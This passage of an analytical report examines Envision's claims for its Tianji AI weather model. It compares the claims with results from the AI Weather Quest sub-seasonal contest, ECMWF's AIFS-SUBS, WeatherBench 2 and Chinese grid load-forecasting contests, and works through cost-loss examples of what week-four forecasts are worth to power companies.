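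#### A weak benchmark for rain

The IFS's precipitation score is low partly because of how ECMWF corrects the forecast. Guan and colleagues found that the standard correction, which takes its limits from the model's own past forecasts, works well for temperature and pressure but lowers the precipitation score. Over 2016 to 2024, the raw forecast scored about 0.023 and the corrected one about zero. In the regions surrounding about 2,400 floods, the raw forecast scored 0.04 to 0.06 on a measure of skill in forecasting the wettest 5% of weeks. The standard correction brought that score close to zero, while PBC raised it by 76 to 92%.

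Dry places may be part of the explanation. A count against the actual limits can reflect how often weeks have no rain, but a count against the model's own limits may not, especially if the model produces drizzle where none falls. If so, some of AI's apparent advantage in forecasting rain comes from describing dry climates correctly rather than from predicting wet weeks. But MicroDuet's precipitation scores of 0.06 to 0.07 in SON 2025 are well above the raw forecast's score in the long test, so the benchmark can't explain the whole advantage.

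### LP: under 100 lines of code

LP is Lu Peng, an engineer at the Jiangsu Climate Center. His model, LPM, makes two sets of probabilities from ECMWF's dynamical forecast and blends them. One set uses the standard correction. For the other, he subtracts the forecast's average error over the past four weeks for temperature and the past three weeks for pressure, leaves precipitation uncorrected, and then compares all three with the limits from ERA5.

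The blend beat either set alone for precipitation, and the set that used ERA5's limits clearly outscored the standard one. Lu reported a particularly large gain in South Asia. This fits the explanation above, because December to February is mostly dry there.

LP's advantage over the IFS came mostly from precipitation, which accounted for about three quarters of the difference in the average in the first window. In the second window it accounted for nearly all of the difference, because a gain for temperature and a loss for pressure nearly cancelled out. The precipitation method took fewer than 100 lines of additional code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. Lu called it a new baseline rather than the state of the art. A team can therefore reach the top three without a new weather model, so Arcana's rank alone is weak evidence of how good its network is.

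### CMAandFDU: three versions of Fengshun

CMAandFDU's simplest model, Fengshun, is the team's version of the sub-seasonal model FuXi-S2S. It learns from ERA5 and starts each forecast from two consecutive days of weather. Fengshun predicts the five probabilities directly, so the team doesn't have to run it on many past dates to set its limits. This makes it easy to update, but the team describes its scores as relatively limited.

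FengshunAdjust combines several versions of the model. One uses the original training objective, another is trained to minimise a continuous form of the RPS, and a third is a diffusion model, which produces forecasts by gradually removing random noise. Another network merges their outputs. The versions make different errors, so the combination can be more reliable than any single version. On ECMWF's *CMAandFDU* page, the team describes FengshunAdjust as purely data-driven. FengshunHybrid then adds ECMWF's dynamical forecast.

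The data-driven versions start from old data. The team says it receives ERA5 six days behind real time, so on Sunday its newest data are from Monday, three days before the official start of the forecast. Two of Arcana's models avoid this delay by starting from ECMWF's current analysis. CMAandFDU planned a similar change after SON 2025, but it still describes the old arrangement in its later answers for FengshunAdjust.

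The team also reported that its precipitation forecasts were blurred, which it is still trying to improve.

FengshunAdjust matters for Envision's claim because it led JJA 2026 for at least part of the season. If the team's description of it still applied, a purely data-driven model had topped the Quest's rankings before Envision's announcement. ECMWF calls FengshunAdjust a hybrid in one place in its March analysis, but this is probably a mistake, since the table and chart in the same article list FengshunHybrid as the hybrid model.

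### ECMWF's own entry

ECMWF competes in its own contest as team AIFS. It named AIFS the team with the best-ranked purely data-driven model of DJF 2025. Two teams that corrected dynamical forecasts finished ahead of AIFS. The scores are public, so readers can check ECMWF's ranking of its own team.

The organisers also examined three cold spells in January 2026, in Europe, across Eurasia and in North America. The team's model AIFShera scored relatively well in all three. But ECMWF chose the events for their severity, so these results don't show how often the model predicts cold spells that never arrive.

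Another of its models, AIFSgaia, is an early version of AIFS-SUBS, which ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026. Schloer and colleagues compared AIFSgaia with the IFS over the contest's first six months. AIFSgaia's average score was slightly higher, but not significantly so. The IFS did better for temperature, the two were level for pressure, and AIFSgaia was significantly better for precipitation in the first window. AIFSgaia did significantly better for temperature and pressure over Europe and Eurasia, but it did worse over the tropical Pacific.

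AIFSgaia is probably weak in the Pacific because it predicts only the atmosphere, while the dynamical model also simulates how the ocean changes. Schloer and colleagues expect that adding an ocean and land component would help most over land and in the tropics.

AI models designed for shorter forecasts perform much worse at the contest's range. The Kenyan team Fahamu ran an earlier public version of AIFS that far ahead, at a computing cost of about $40 a week. Its weekly precipitation scores in SON 2025 were between −1.0 and −1.5, and its temperature scores were mostly below zero. Schloer and colleagues found that a newer version of the same short-range model develops strong biases when run this far ahead.

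### AIFS-SUBS

AIFS-SUBS is ECMWF's first AI model built for sub-seasonal forecasts. According to ECMWF, it now runs in real time as an experimental service, with public charts and a free download of the trained model. It forecasts up to six weeks ahead on a grid of about one degree.

Its predecessor, described in *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), did considerably better than the IFS two to three weeks ahead. At longer ranges its advantage came mainly from smaller average biases, and once the researchers removed the biases, the two models were about equally good. In the stratosphere it was significantly worse than the IFS.

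For AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF lengthened the time step from six hours to one day. The model reaches the end of week six in 42 steps instead of the older model's 168, which gives errors fewer chances to build up. ECMWF also added more levels in the stratosphere, so that the model can follow a breakdown of the polar winds. Another added variable is the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere. High rain clouds block much of that radiation, so it shows where the heavy rain of the Madden-Julian Oscillation is.

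ECMWF kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of training for tests. Over those years the model's probability forecasts were about as good as the IFS's from week two to week six, with smaller biases overall:

| Test | AIFS-SUBS | IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Useful forecasts of the oscillation's rain pattern | 33 days ahead | 25 days ahead |
| Forecasts that predicted the January 2009 polar breakdown, from 13 January | Half | None |
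| Polar breakdowns produced in all winter test forecasts | 112 | 98 |
| Share of those with a strong effect at the surface | 49% | 51% |

The eight-day gain applies only to the rain part of the oscillation. On the usual index, which also includes winds, the difference between the models' probability scores was not significant beyond day 12. The five years contain few independent episodes of the oscillation, and the model had trained on years before and after them. Schloer and colleagues treat the live contest as the stricter test of how well the model forecasts the future, though six months of forecasts is also a small sample.

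AIFS-SUBS has since succeeded in a live forecast. ECMWF reports in its announcement that 45 members of the ensemble predicted the breakdown of the polar winds on 10 November 2026 17 days ahead.

Its clearest advantage over the IFS is that a single forecast uses about 200 times less energy. Part of the saving comes from the coarser grid and from having 18 vertical levels instead of 137. ECMWF's researchers suggest using the saving to run ensembles of around 1,000 forecasts. That would remove nearly all the penalty for a small ensemble, but it wouldn't correct errors that all the forecasts share.

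### Does machine learning beat physics at this range?

In ECMWF's analysis of the first two seasons, how well machine learning did against the IFS depended on whether it had a dynamical forecast to work with. MicroDuet, which does, significantly outscored the IFS for every variable in both windows. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid beat it significantly only for precipitation. *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that correcting dynamical forecasts gave the highest skill in the first season.

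A post-processing model won both seasons, although only eight of the 38 models that qualified for a season ranking in those two seasons were of that type. ECMWF classed the others as data-driven (19), hybrid (seven) or unknown (four).

ECMWF found earlier that AI models outscored dynamical ones globally in autumn 2025. That result looks more favourable to AI, but the comparison grouped data-driven models with those that correct dynamical forecasts, so it doesn't show that AI can do without physics.

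AIFSgaia beat climatology over most of the globe, and its skill covered the most continuous areas for pressure. It did worse than climatology for temperature in parts of the deep tropics and for precipitation in scattered areas of land. Schloer and colleagues warn that some of its biggest gains over the IFS for precipitation were in places with very little rain, where small differences can inflate the relative score.

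### Why a data-driven leader would matter

In March 2026, ECMWF found that every machine-learning model that significantly outscored the leading dynamical systems still relied on dynamical forecasts. If a purely data-driven model finished first over a full season against MicroEnsemble at full strength, that would be evidence that an AI model can now match a physics-based forecast with the best corrections applied.

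Such a result would make good forecasts at this range available to many more organisations. A weather service or energy company could produce its own forecasts without running a supercomputer or waiting two days for ECMWF's dynamical forecast. It could also rerun the forecasts with different starting data or produce very large ensembles. The forecasts would still depend indirectly on physics-based models, through ERA5 and the analysis of current weather.

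When Guan and colleagues applied PBC to AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 2025, the average score doubled from about 0.03 to 0.06, with no change to the weather model. The PBC code is public, and any data-driven team could use something similar. Arcana's lead could come partly from such a correction, so a first place alone would not show that its network represents the atmosphere better than its rivals' models do.

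ECMWF plans to add an average of the data-driven models to the leaderboards, as its advisory board suggested. A data-driven entry that beat this average over several seasons would do better than anyone could by simply combining the existing AI forecasts. If its errors also differed from those of the IFS, ECMWF could gain more by combining the two than by replacing one with the other.

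## Tianji's other contest results and its use in power systems

Besides the Quest result, Envision's October publicity for Tianji lists a top-tier place in WeatherBench 2 (a Google benchmark for weather models), first place in a trial at China's weather service, and wins in two contests held by Chinese grid companies.

| Contest | What entrants forecast | How far ahead | Who runs it | Public evidence for Tianji's place |
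|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherBench 2 | Global weather | Up to 15 days | Google Research | A chart in Envision's publicity; the scoring code is public |
| Trial of AI weather models | Weather, as single forecasts without probabilities | Probably up to 15 days | China Meteorological Administration (CMA) | Envision's statement |
| State Grid contest | Electricity demand, mainly in central China | Not stated | State Grid | Envision's statement |
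| Southern Grid contest | Electricity demand in five southern provinces | Not stated | China Southern Power Grid | Press reports of a score and a margin |

### WeatherBench 2

WeatherBench 2 scores forecasts of past weather. Google Research's *Headline scorecards (2020)* compares each model's typical error in 2020 with that of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, and a second set of scorecards compares probability forecasts with ECMWF's ensemble. The WeatherBench 2 home page gives the range as 1 to 15 days, which ends before the Quest's first forecast window, and mentions longer forecasts only as a possible extension.

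In September, Envision said that only Tianji and Google's WeatherNext 2 had reached the "first tier". 中金在线 reported this under a headline that ranked Tianji first in the world, but by 21 October it was describing the two models as neck and neck. Envision seems to have based the tier on its own reading of a chart in which darker blue means a better score. Google Research's *FAQ* says the benchmark offers many measures "rather than determining a single 'best model'".

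In July 2026 the FAQ described 14 machine learning models, including FGN, which Google names as the design behind WeatherNext 2. Tianji wasn't among them, but Envision announced its result two months later, so Google may have added it since. If Envision instead ran the public code on its own forecasts, the scores could still be right. WeatherBench 2's *Official Evaluation* lists the commands used to produce the official results, so anyone could repeat the test if Envision released Tianji's forecasts for 2020.

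Envision hasn't said whether Tianji's training data included 2020. If it did, the model was tested on weather it had been trained on. Even if it didn't, a test on past weather is weaker evidence than a live contest.

Envision says Tianji beat Google's model on wind speed and precipitation. The precipitation result is weak evidence, because the benchmark compares rain forecasts with reanalyses such as ERA5. Google Research says nobody should use such data to judge skill in forecasting rain, and that it includes the precipitation scores mainly to show the method.

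Wind is a better test, and more relevant to Envision's business. But the benchmark's surface wind is 10 metres above the ground, well below the hub of a modern turbine, and the main scorecards use squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. Google Research notes that the average of ECMWF's ensemble often scores very well on such measures although it isn't a realistic forecast. Smoothing is a problem for wind power because power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed until the turbine reaches full output. If speeds of 6 and 10 metres per second are equally likely, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 8. The cube of 8 is 512, but the average of the two cubes is 608, so a power estimate based on 8 would be 16% too low.

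Google now also publishes results for a newer model, WeatherNext 3. A tie with WeatherNext 2 would still be a strong result for a wind-turbine maker.

### The Chinese weather service's trial

中华网's *14支清华战队、36小时极限开发竞赛，“远景天机”与清华共筑物理AI人才生态* (2026) makes the claim most carefully, saying that Tianji was first overall in the "rolling" ranking of the deterministic track. A deterministic forecast gives a single value, such as 31 degrees, with no probabilities. In September the claim was broader. 新浪网 reported that Tianji was currently first overall among more than 20 models and providers, without mentioning a track, and a newspaper commentary by 吴蔚 (2026), *多重因素同向发力助推人工智能“加速跑”*, omitted both the track and the word "currently".

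The trial's rolling ranking can change quickly. The Star's *Huawei’s AI weather model among top performers in China tests* (2025) describes an earlier round with more than a dozen models, in which Huawei's Pangu-Weather rose from seventh in January to second in May. The newspaper took the ranks from CMA data, so the organiser has a table that could confirm or refute Envision's claim. The CMA also said it would give the best models priority for use in provincial weather offices.

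The CMA launched a second trial in April 2026, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026). 赵广立 (2026) reports in *“精”益求精！第二届AI气象预报模型示范计划在雄安启动* that the trial has three parts, covering forecasts for 0 to 3 hours, 0 to 15 days and 15 to 60 days ahead, and that it assesses ensembles and uncertainty for the first time. Envision doesn't say which trial it led, but the number of entrants and the timing suggest it was the second.

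The trial's 15-to-60-day part covers both of the Quest's forecast windows, so a good result there would directly support Tianji's first place. Envision has not announced one. It may not have entered that part, or the CMA may have scored too few forecasts by the autumn to produce a ranking. This part would be the most useful one to ask Envision about first.

### The grid companies' contests

The two grid contests are about load, the amount of electricity customers use. A grid operator needs to forecast load because supply and demand have to match at every moment. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays for standby power stations it doesn't need, and if it's too low, the operator may run short of electricity.

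State Grid's contest began in June 2026. According to 新浪网, it covers the central China grid, four provincial grids within it, and total demand in each province that State Grid serves, and Tianji has led since the first day. Envision also claims accuracy above 98% in central China, but doesn't compare this with another forecast. Demand follows a regular daily and weekly pattern, so a simple forecast can also be accurate. If copying last week's demand gave 95% accuracy, Tianji would have cut the error from 5% to 2%, a reduction of 60%. If a standard method already gave 97.5%, the reduction would be 20%.

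金融界's *远景天机大模型132.34分登顶南网AI竞赛，领先第二名3.82分，能源AI布局提速* (2026) reports that Tianji led the June 2026 table in China Southern Power Grid's contest with 132.34 points, 3.82 ahead of the runner-up. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also doesn't explain the scoring. A total above 100 can't be a simple percentage, and without the formula readers can't tell how much more accurate Tianji's forecasts were than the runner-up's.

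The reported leads in Guangdong, the province with the most influence on the southern grid's load, are much larger. 中金在线 reports a lead of more than 20 points in Guangdong and other important provinces, while 新浪网 reports 10 to 20 points in Guangdong and the city of Shenzhen. Both can be consistent with a narrow overall lead. For instance, if the total were a plain average over five provinces, a 20-point lead in Guangdong alone would add 4 points to the overall lead, and Tianji would have been about level with the runner-up in the other four.

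For 2025, Envision claims first place among the "vendors that actually took part" (实际参赛厂家). This wording doesn't rule out a better result by a non-vendor, such as one of the grid company's own teams. The Quest results are much easier to check because ECMWF publishes its tables.

### Why skill at one range doesn't carry over to another

Over the first ten days, a model's score depends mostly on how accurately it places individual storms, but this skill helps little by the Quest's first window. LEAP-STC's *Leaderboard*, a benchmark that includes sub-seasonal forecasts, advises against relying on single forecasts at this range because they are so sensitive to the starting state.

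A short calculation shows how a useful model can fail if its developers don't adjust it. Take forecasts of how far a week's temperature will be from normal, with departures as large on average as the real ones. If their correlation with the real departures is *r*, then

squared error relative to climatology = 2(1 − r)

where 1 means no better than always forecasting normal weather. At ten days, a correlation of 0.6 would give 0.8, which beats climatology. In week four, a correlation of 0.2 would give 1.6, far worse than climatology, although the forecast still contains some information. To extract it, the developers have to shrink every departure to a fifth of its size. In general, multiplying the departures by *r* lowers the relative error to 1 − r², or 0.96 in this case. The WeatherBench 2 scores don't show whether Tianji's developers know how to do this.

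CMAandFDU, which won a season of the Quest, found the change difficult. In answers ECMWF published, the team contrasted the contest's five ranges with the squared-error training usually used for AI models and said it was still looking for a better approach. Fahamu's poor results with a short-range version of AIFS are a more direct warning.

Load forecasting is less closely related to the Quest because weather is only one of its inputs. As 新浪网 points out, a temperature of 35 degrees affects demand differently on an ordinary working day and on the fifth day of a heatwave, and holidays and factory output also matter. Suppose each extra degree on a hot day adds 3% to demand. A team whose temperature forecast for tomorrow is off by 0.9 degrees would then have an advantage of only 0.3 percentage points over a team that is off by 1 degree, and a rival could easily make that up by handling holidays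 better. Envision would have to run the same load model with another centre's weather forecasts and compare the errors to find out how much Tianji's forecasts contribute.

A model that forecasts week four well won't necessarily forecast tomorrow well, either. LP reached the Quest's top three by correcting ECMWF's forecasts with a short program, which is no use for predicting tomorrow afternoon's wind at a particular site. Arcana can't make that prediction by itself because it works with daily averages.

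Envision's other results make its first place somewhat more believable, because they suggest a capable team with good data. They would be stronger evidence if Envision showed that the same model had produced them.

### What a forecast for week four is worth to a power company

The Quest's three variables are more useful for predicting electricity demand and hydropower than for predicting wind or solar output. Hot weeks raise demand for cooling, cold weeks raise demand for heating, and rain fills reservoirs. WeatherBench 2 scores wind forecasts, which the Quest does not. Neither scores forecasts of sunshine, so neither tests Envision's claims about solar power.

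Ordering fuel is probably the clearest use. Coal and liquefied gas can take weeks to arrive, so a company that expects high demand late next month may have to order now. Reservoirs can also store energy for weeks, so an operator can hold back water for a hot week, but may have to spill it if heavy rain comes first. This matters in southern China, which has surplus hydropower in the wet season and tight supply in the dry season, according to a notice for a price-forecasting contest (China Society for Hydropower Engineering, 2026).

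Batteries are different because they usually charge and discharge within a day. 新浪网 describes a battery project in Britain that uses Envision's software and is meant to supply 2.2 million homes for two hours. Its operator needs to know tonight's and tomorrow's prices. A forecast for week four could help the operator decide when to take the battery out of service, but not when to charge it.

A forecast can help a company move a power station's planned maintenance shutdown away from a week that is likely to be hot. Work on wind turbines needs calm weather on particular days, so a weekly average is only good enough for a provisional booking, and the crew would still wait for the short-range forecast before lifting a blade.

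The hydropower society's notice describes an electricity market across five southern provinces that has set prices every day since June 2025. A forecast for week four is of little use for predicting any one day's price, but it could help a company decide how much power to buy or sell in advance under a weekly or monthly contract. The company profits only if the forecast contains information that other traders lack. Arcana's Quest entries will give nobody an exclusive advantage, because from the winter season everyone can download them in time to use them.

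#### A cost-loss example

Suppose a company can prepare for a hot week, one in the hottest fifth of past values, by buying extra fuel and postponing maintenance. Preparing costs 30 whether or not the week turns out hot, and avoids a loss of 100 if it does. If the probability of a hot week is *p*, the expected loss without preparing is 100*p*, so preparing is cheaper when *p* is above 0.30.

| Probability of a hot week | Expected cost if unprepared | Cost if prepared | Cheaper choice |
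|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 15 | 30 | Do nothing |
| 0.20 (climatology) | 20 | 30 | Do nothing |
| 0.35 | 35 | 30 | Prepare |

A company that relies on climatology never prepares. If a reliable forecast gives a 35% chance of a hot week, meaning that hot weeks follow such forecasts 35% of the time, preparing lowers that week's expected cost from 35 to 30. Preparing is the right decision even though it will turn out to be unnecessary 65% of the time.

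The saving over a year is smaller, because most forecasts don't change the decision. If the forecast is 0.35 in a quarter of weeks and 0.15 in the rest, which averages 0.20, the company's expected cost falls from 20 a week to 18.75. Perfect forecasts would lower it to 6, because the company would prepare only for the one week in five that is hot. The imperfect forecasts therefore provide about 9% of the possible saving. Forecasters call this share the relative economic value, and *WeatherNext evaluations* lists it among the measures for Google's models. The squared error of these forecasts would be about 5% lower than climatology's, which is roughly the skill that good teams show in the Quest.

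These forecasts help only companies whose cost of preparing is between 15% and 35% of the loss, so they would be worthless to many others. If preparing cost 10, the company would prepare every week, because even a probability of 0.15 is above its threshold of 0.10. If preparing cost 50, it would never prepare.

An overconfident forecast can turn the saving into a loss. In the earlier example, the ensemble's raw count gave the warmest range a 42% probability, but the corrected probability was 28.8%. A company that trusted the raw figure would spend 30 to avoid an expected loss of 28.8. The Quest penalises this kind of error, so a high score is some evidence that a company can act on a model's probabilities.

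Companies can also wait. Suppose the forecast is nearly certain a few days ahead, but preparing that late costs 60. If the probability today is 0.35, the expected cost of waiting is 0.35 × 60, or 21, which is less than the 30 it costs to prepare now. Preparing early is then cheaper only if the probability is above 0.50, which forecasts for week four seldom reach. These forecasts are therefore most valuable where late preparation is impossible or very expensive, as with fuel that has to come by sea.

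### Envision's claimed gains

Most of Envision's figures for Tianji's benefits concern forecasts much shorter than three to four weeks. For example, its account of the 2026 typhoon season describes 72-hour track forecasts that helped wind farms decide when to stop and restart turbines. Zheng (2026) reports in *Green tech leader Envision unveils model to shape world's largest physical AI* that Dubhe, the energy model that Tianji supports, works in real time. Envision hasn't published any figure for what Tianji's three-to-four-week forecasts have saved a customer.

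#### 30% better power forecasts

中金在线 reports that Tianji has improved the accuracy of renewable power forecasts by more than 30%, and has cut errors in short-term forecasts of wind speed and sunshine by 30% in "key regions". Envision gives no baseline, period or list of sites for either figure.

If the first figure means that accuracy rose by 30%, the old forecasts must have been less than 77% accurate. Raising an accuracy of 85% by 30%, for example, would give more than 110%. Envision may instead mean that the error fell by 30%, for instance from 15% to 10.5%, which would raise accuracy from 85% to 89.5%.

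Even on that reading, the claim is ambitious. Errors in power forecasts also come from broken turbines and orders to reduce output. Suppose the weather forecast accounts for 70% of the squared error in a power forecast and the other causes are independent of it. Cutting the weather error by 30% would cut the typical power error by only about 20%. Cutting the power error by more than 30% would require a larger improvement in the weather forecast or a better method for converting weather into power. That would be much easier to achieve against an old forecasting system than against ECMWF's latest.

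#### 20% higher revenue

Envision's storage system uses forecasts of weather, power output and prices. According to 新浪网, projects in Shandong, Inner Mongolia and Jiangsu showed that it can raise a site's overall revenue by about 20% and its internal rate of return (the yearly return on the investment over the project's life) by about 8%. 中金在线 calls them "benchmark" projects (标杆项目), so they may be Envision's best cases. Envision doesn't say whether it compared these sites with sites that had no storage, with sites whose storage ran on a simpler program, or with their own earlier results. If the other sites had no storage, much of the gain would come from the battery, whichever weather forecast the system used.

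If a project costs 100, runs for 20 years and returns 8% a year, ignoring running costs, a 20% rise in revenue at no extra cost would raise its return to about 10.6%, an improvement of roughly a third. If Envision means a relative improvement of 8%, the return would rise only to 8.64%, which fits a 20% rise in revenue if the project also cost about 14% more to build. If it means 8 percentage points, the return would double to 16%, which would require about 66% more revenue. The relative reading is more plausible, and it makes the 20% much less impressive to an investor because the extra equipment would use up most of the additional revenue.

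Envision could test Tianji's contribution by running the same storage software at the same sites for a year, once with Tianji's forecasts and once with ECMWF's, and publishing the difference in revenue. It has already run a similar comparison, a contest in November in which 14 teams of Tsinghua students forecast the output of 18 real wind farms in six provinces. According to 中华网, the contest's system scored the forecasts against measurements from the sites, and Envision's staff then checked each team's code for data that wouldn't have been available in time. But the main task was to forecast the same day's output, and the contest compared the students with each other rather than Tianji with its rivals.
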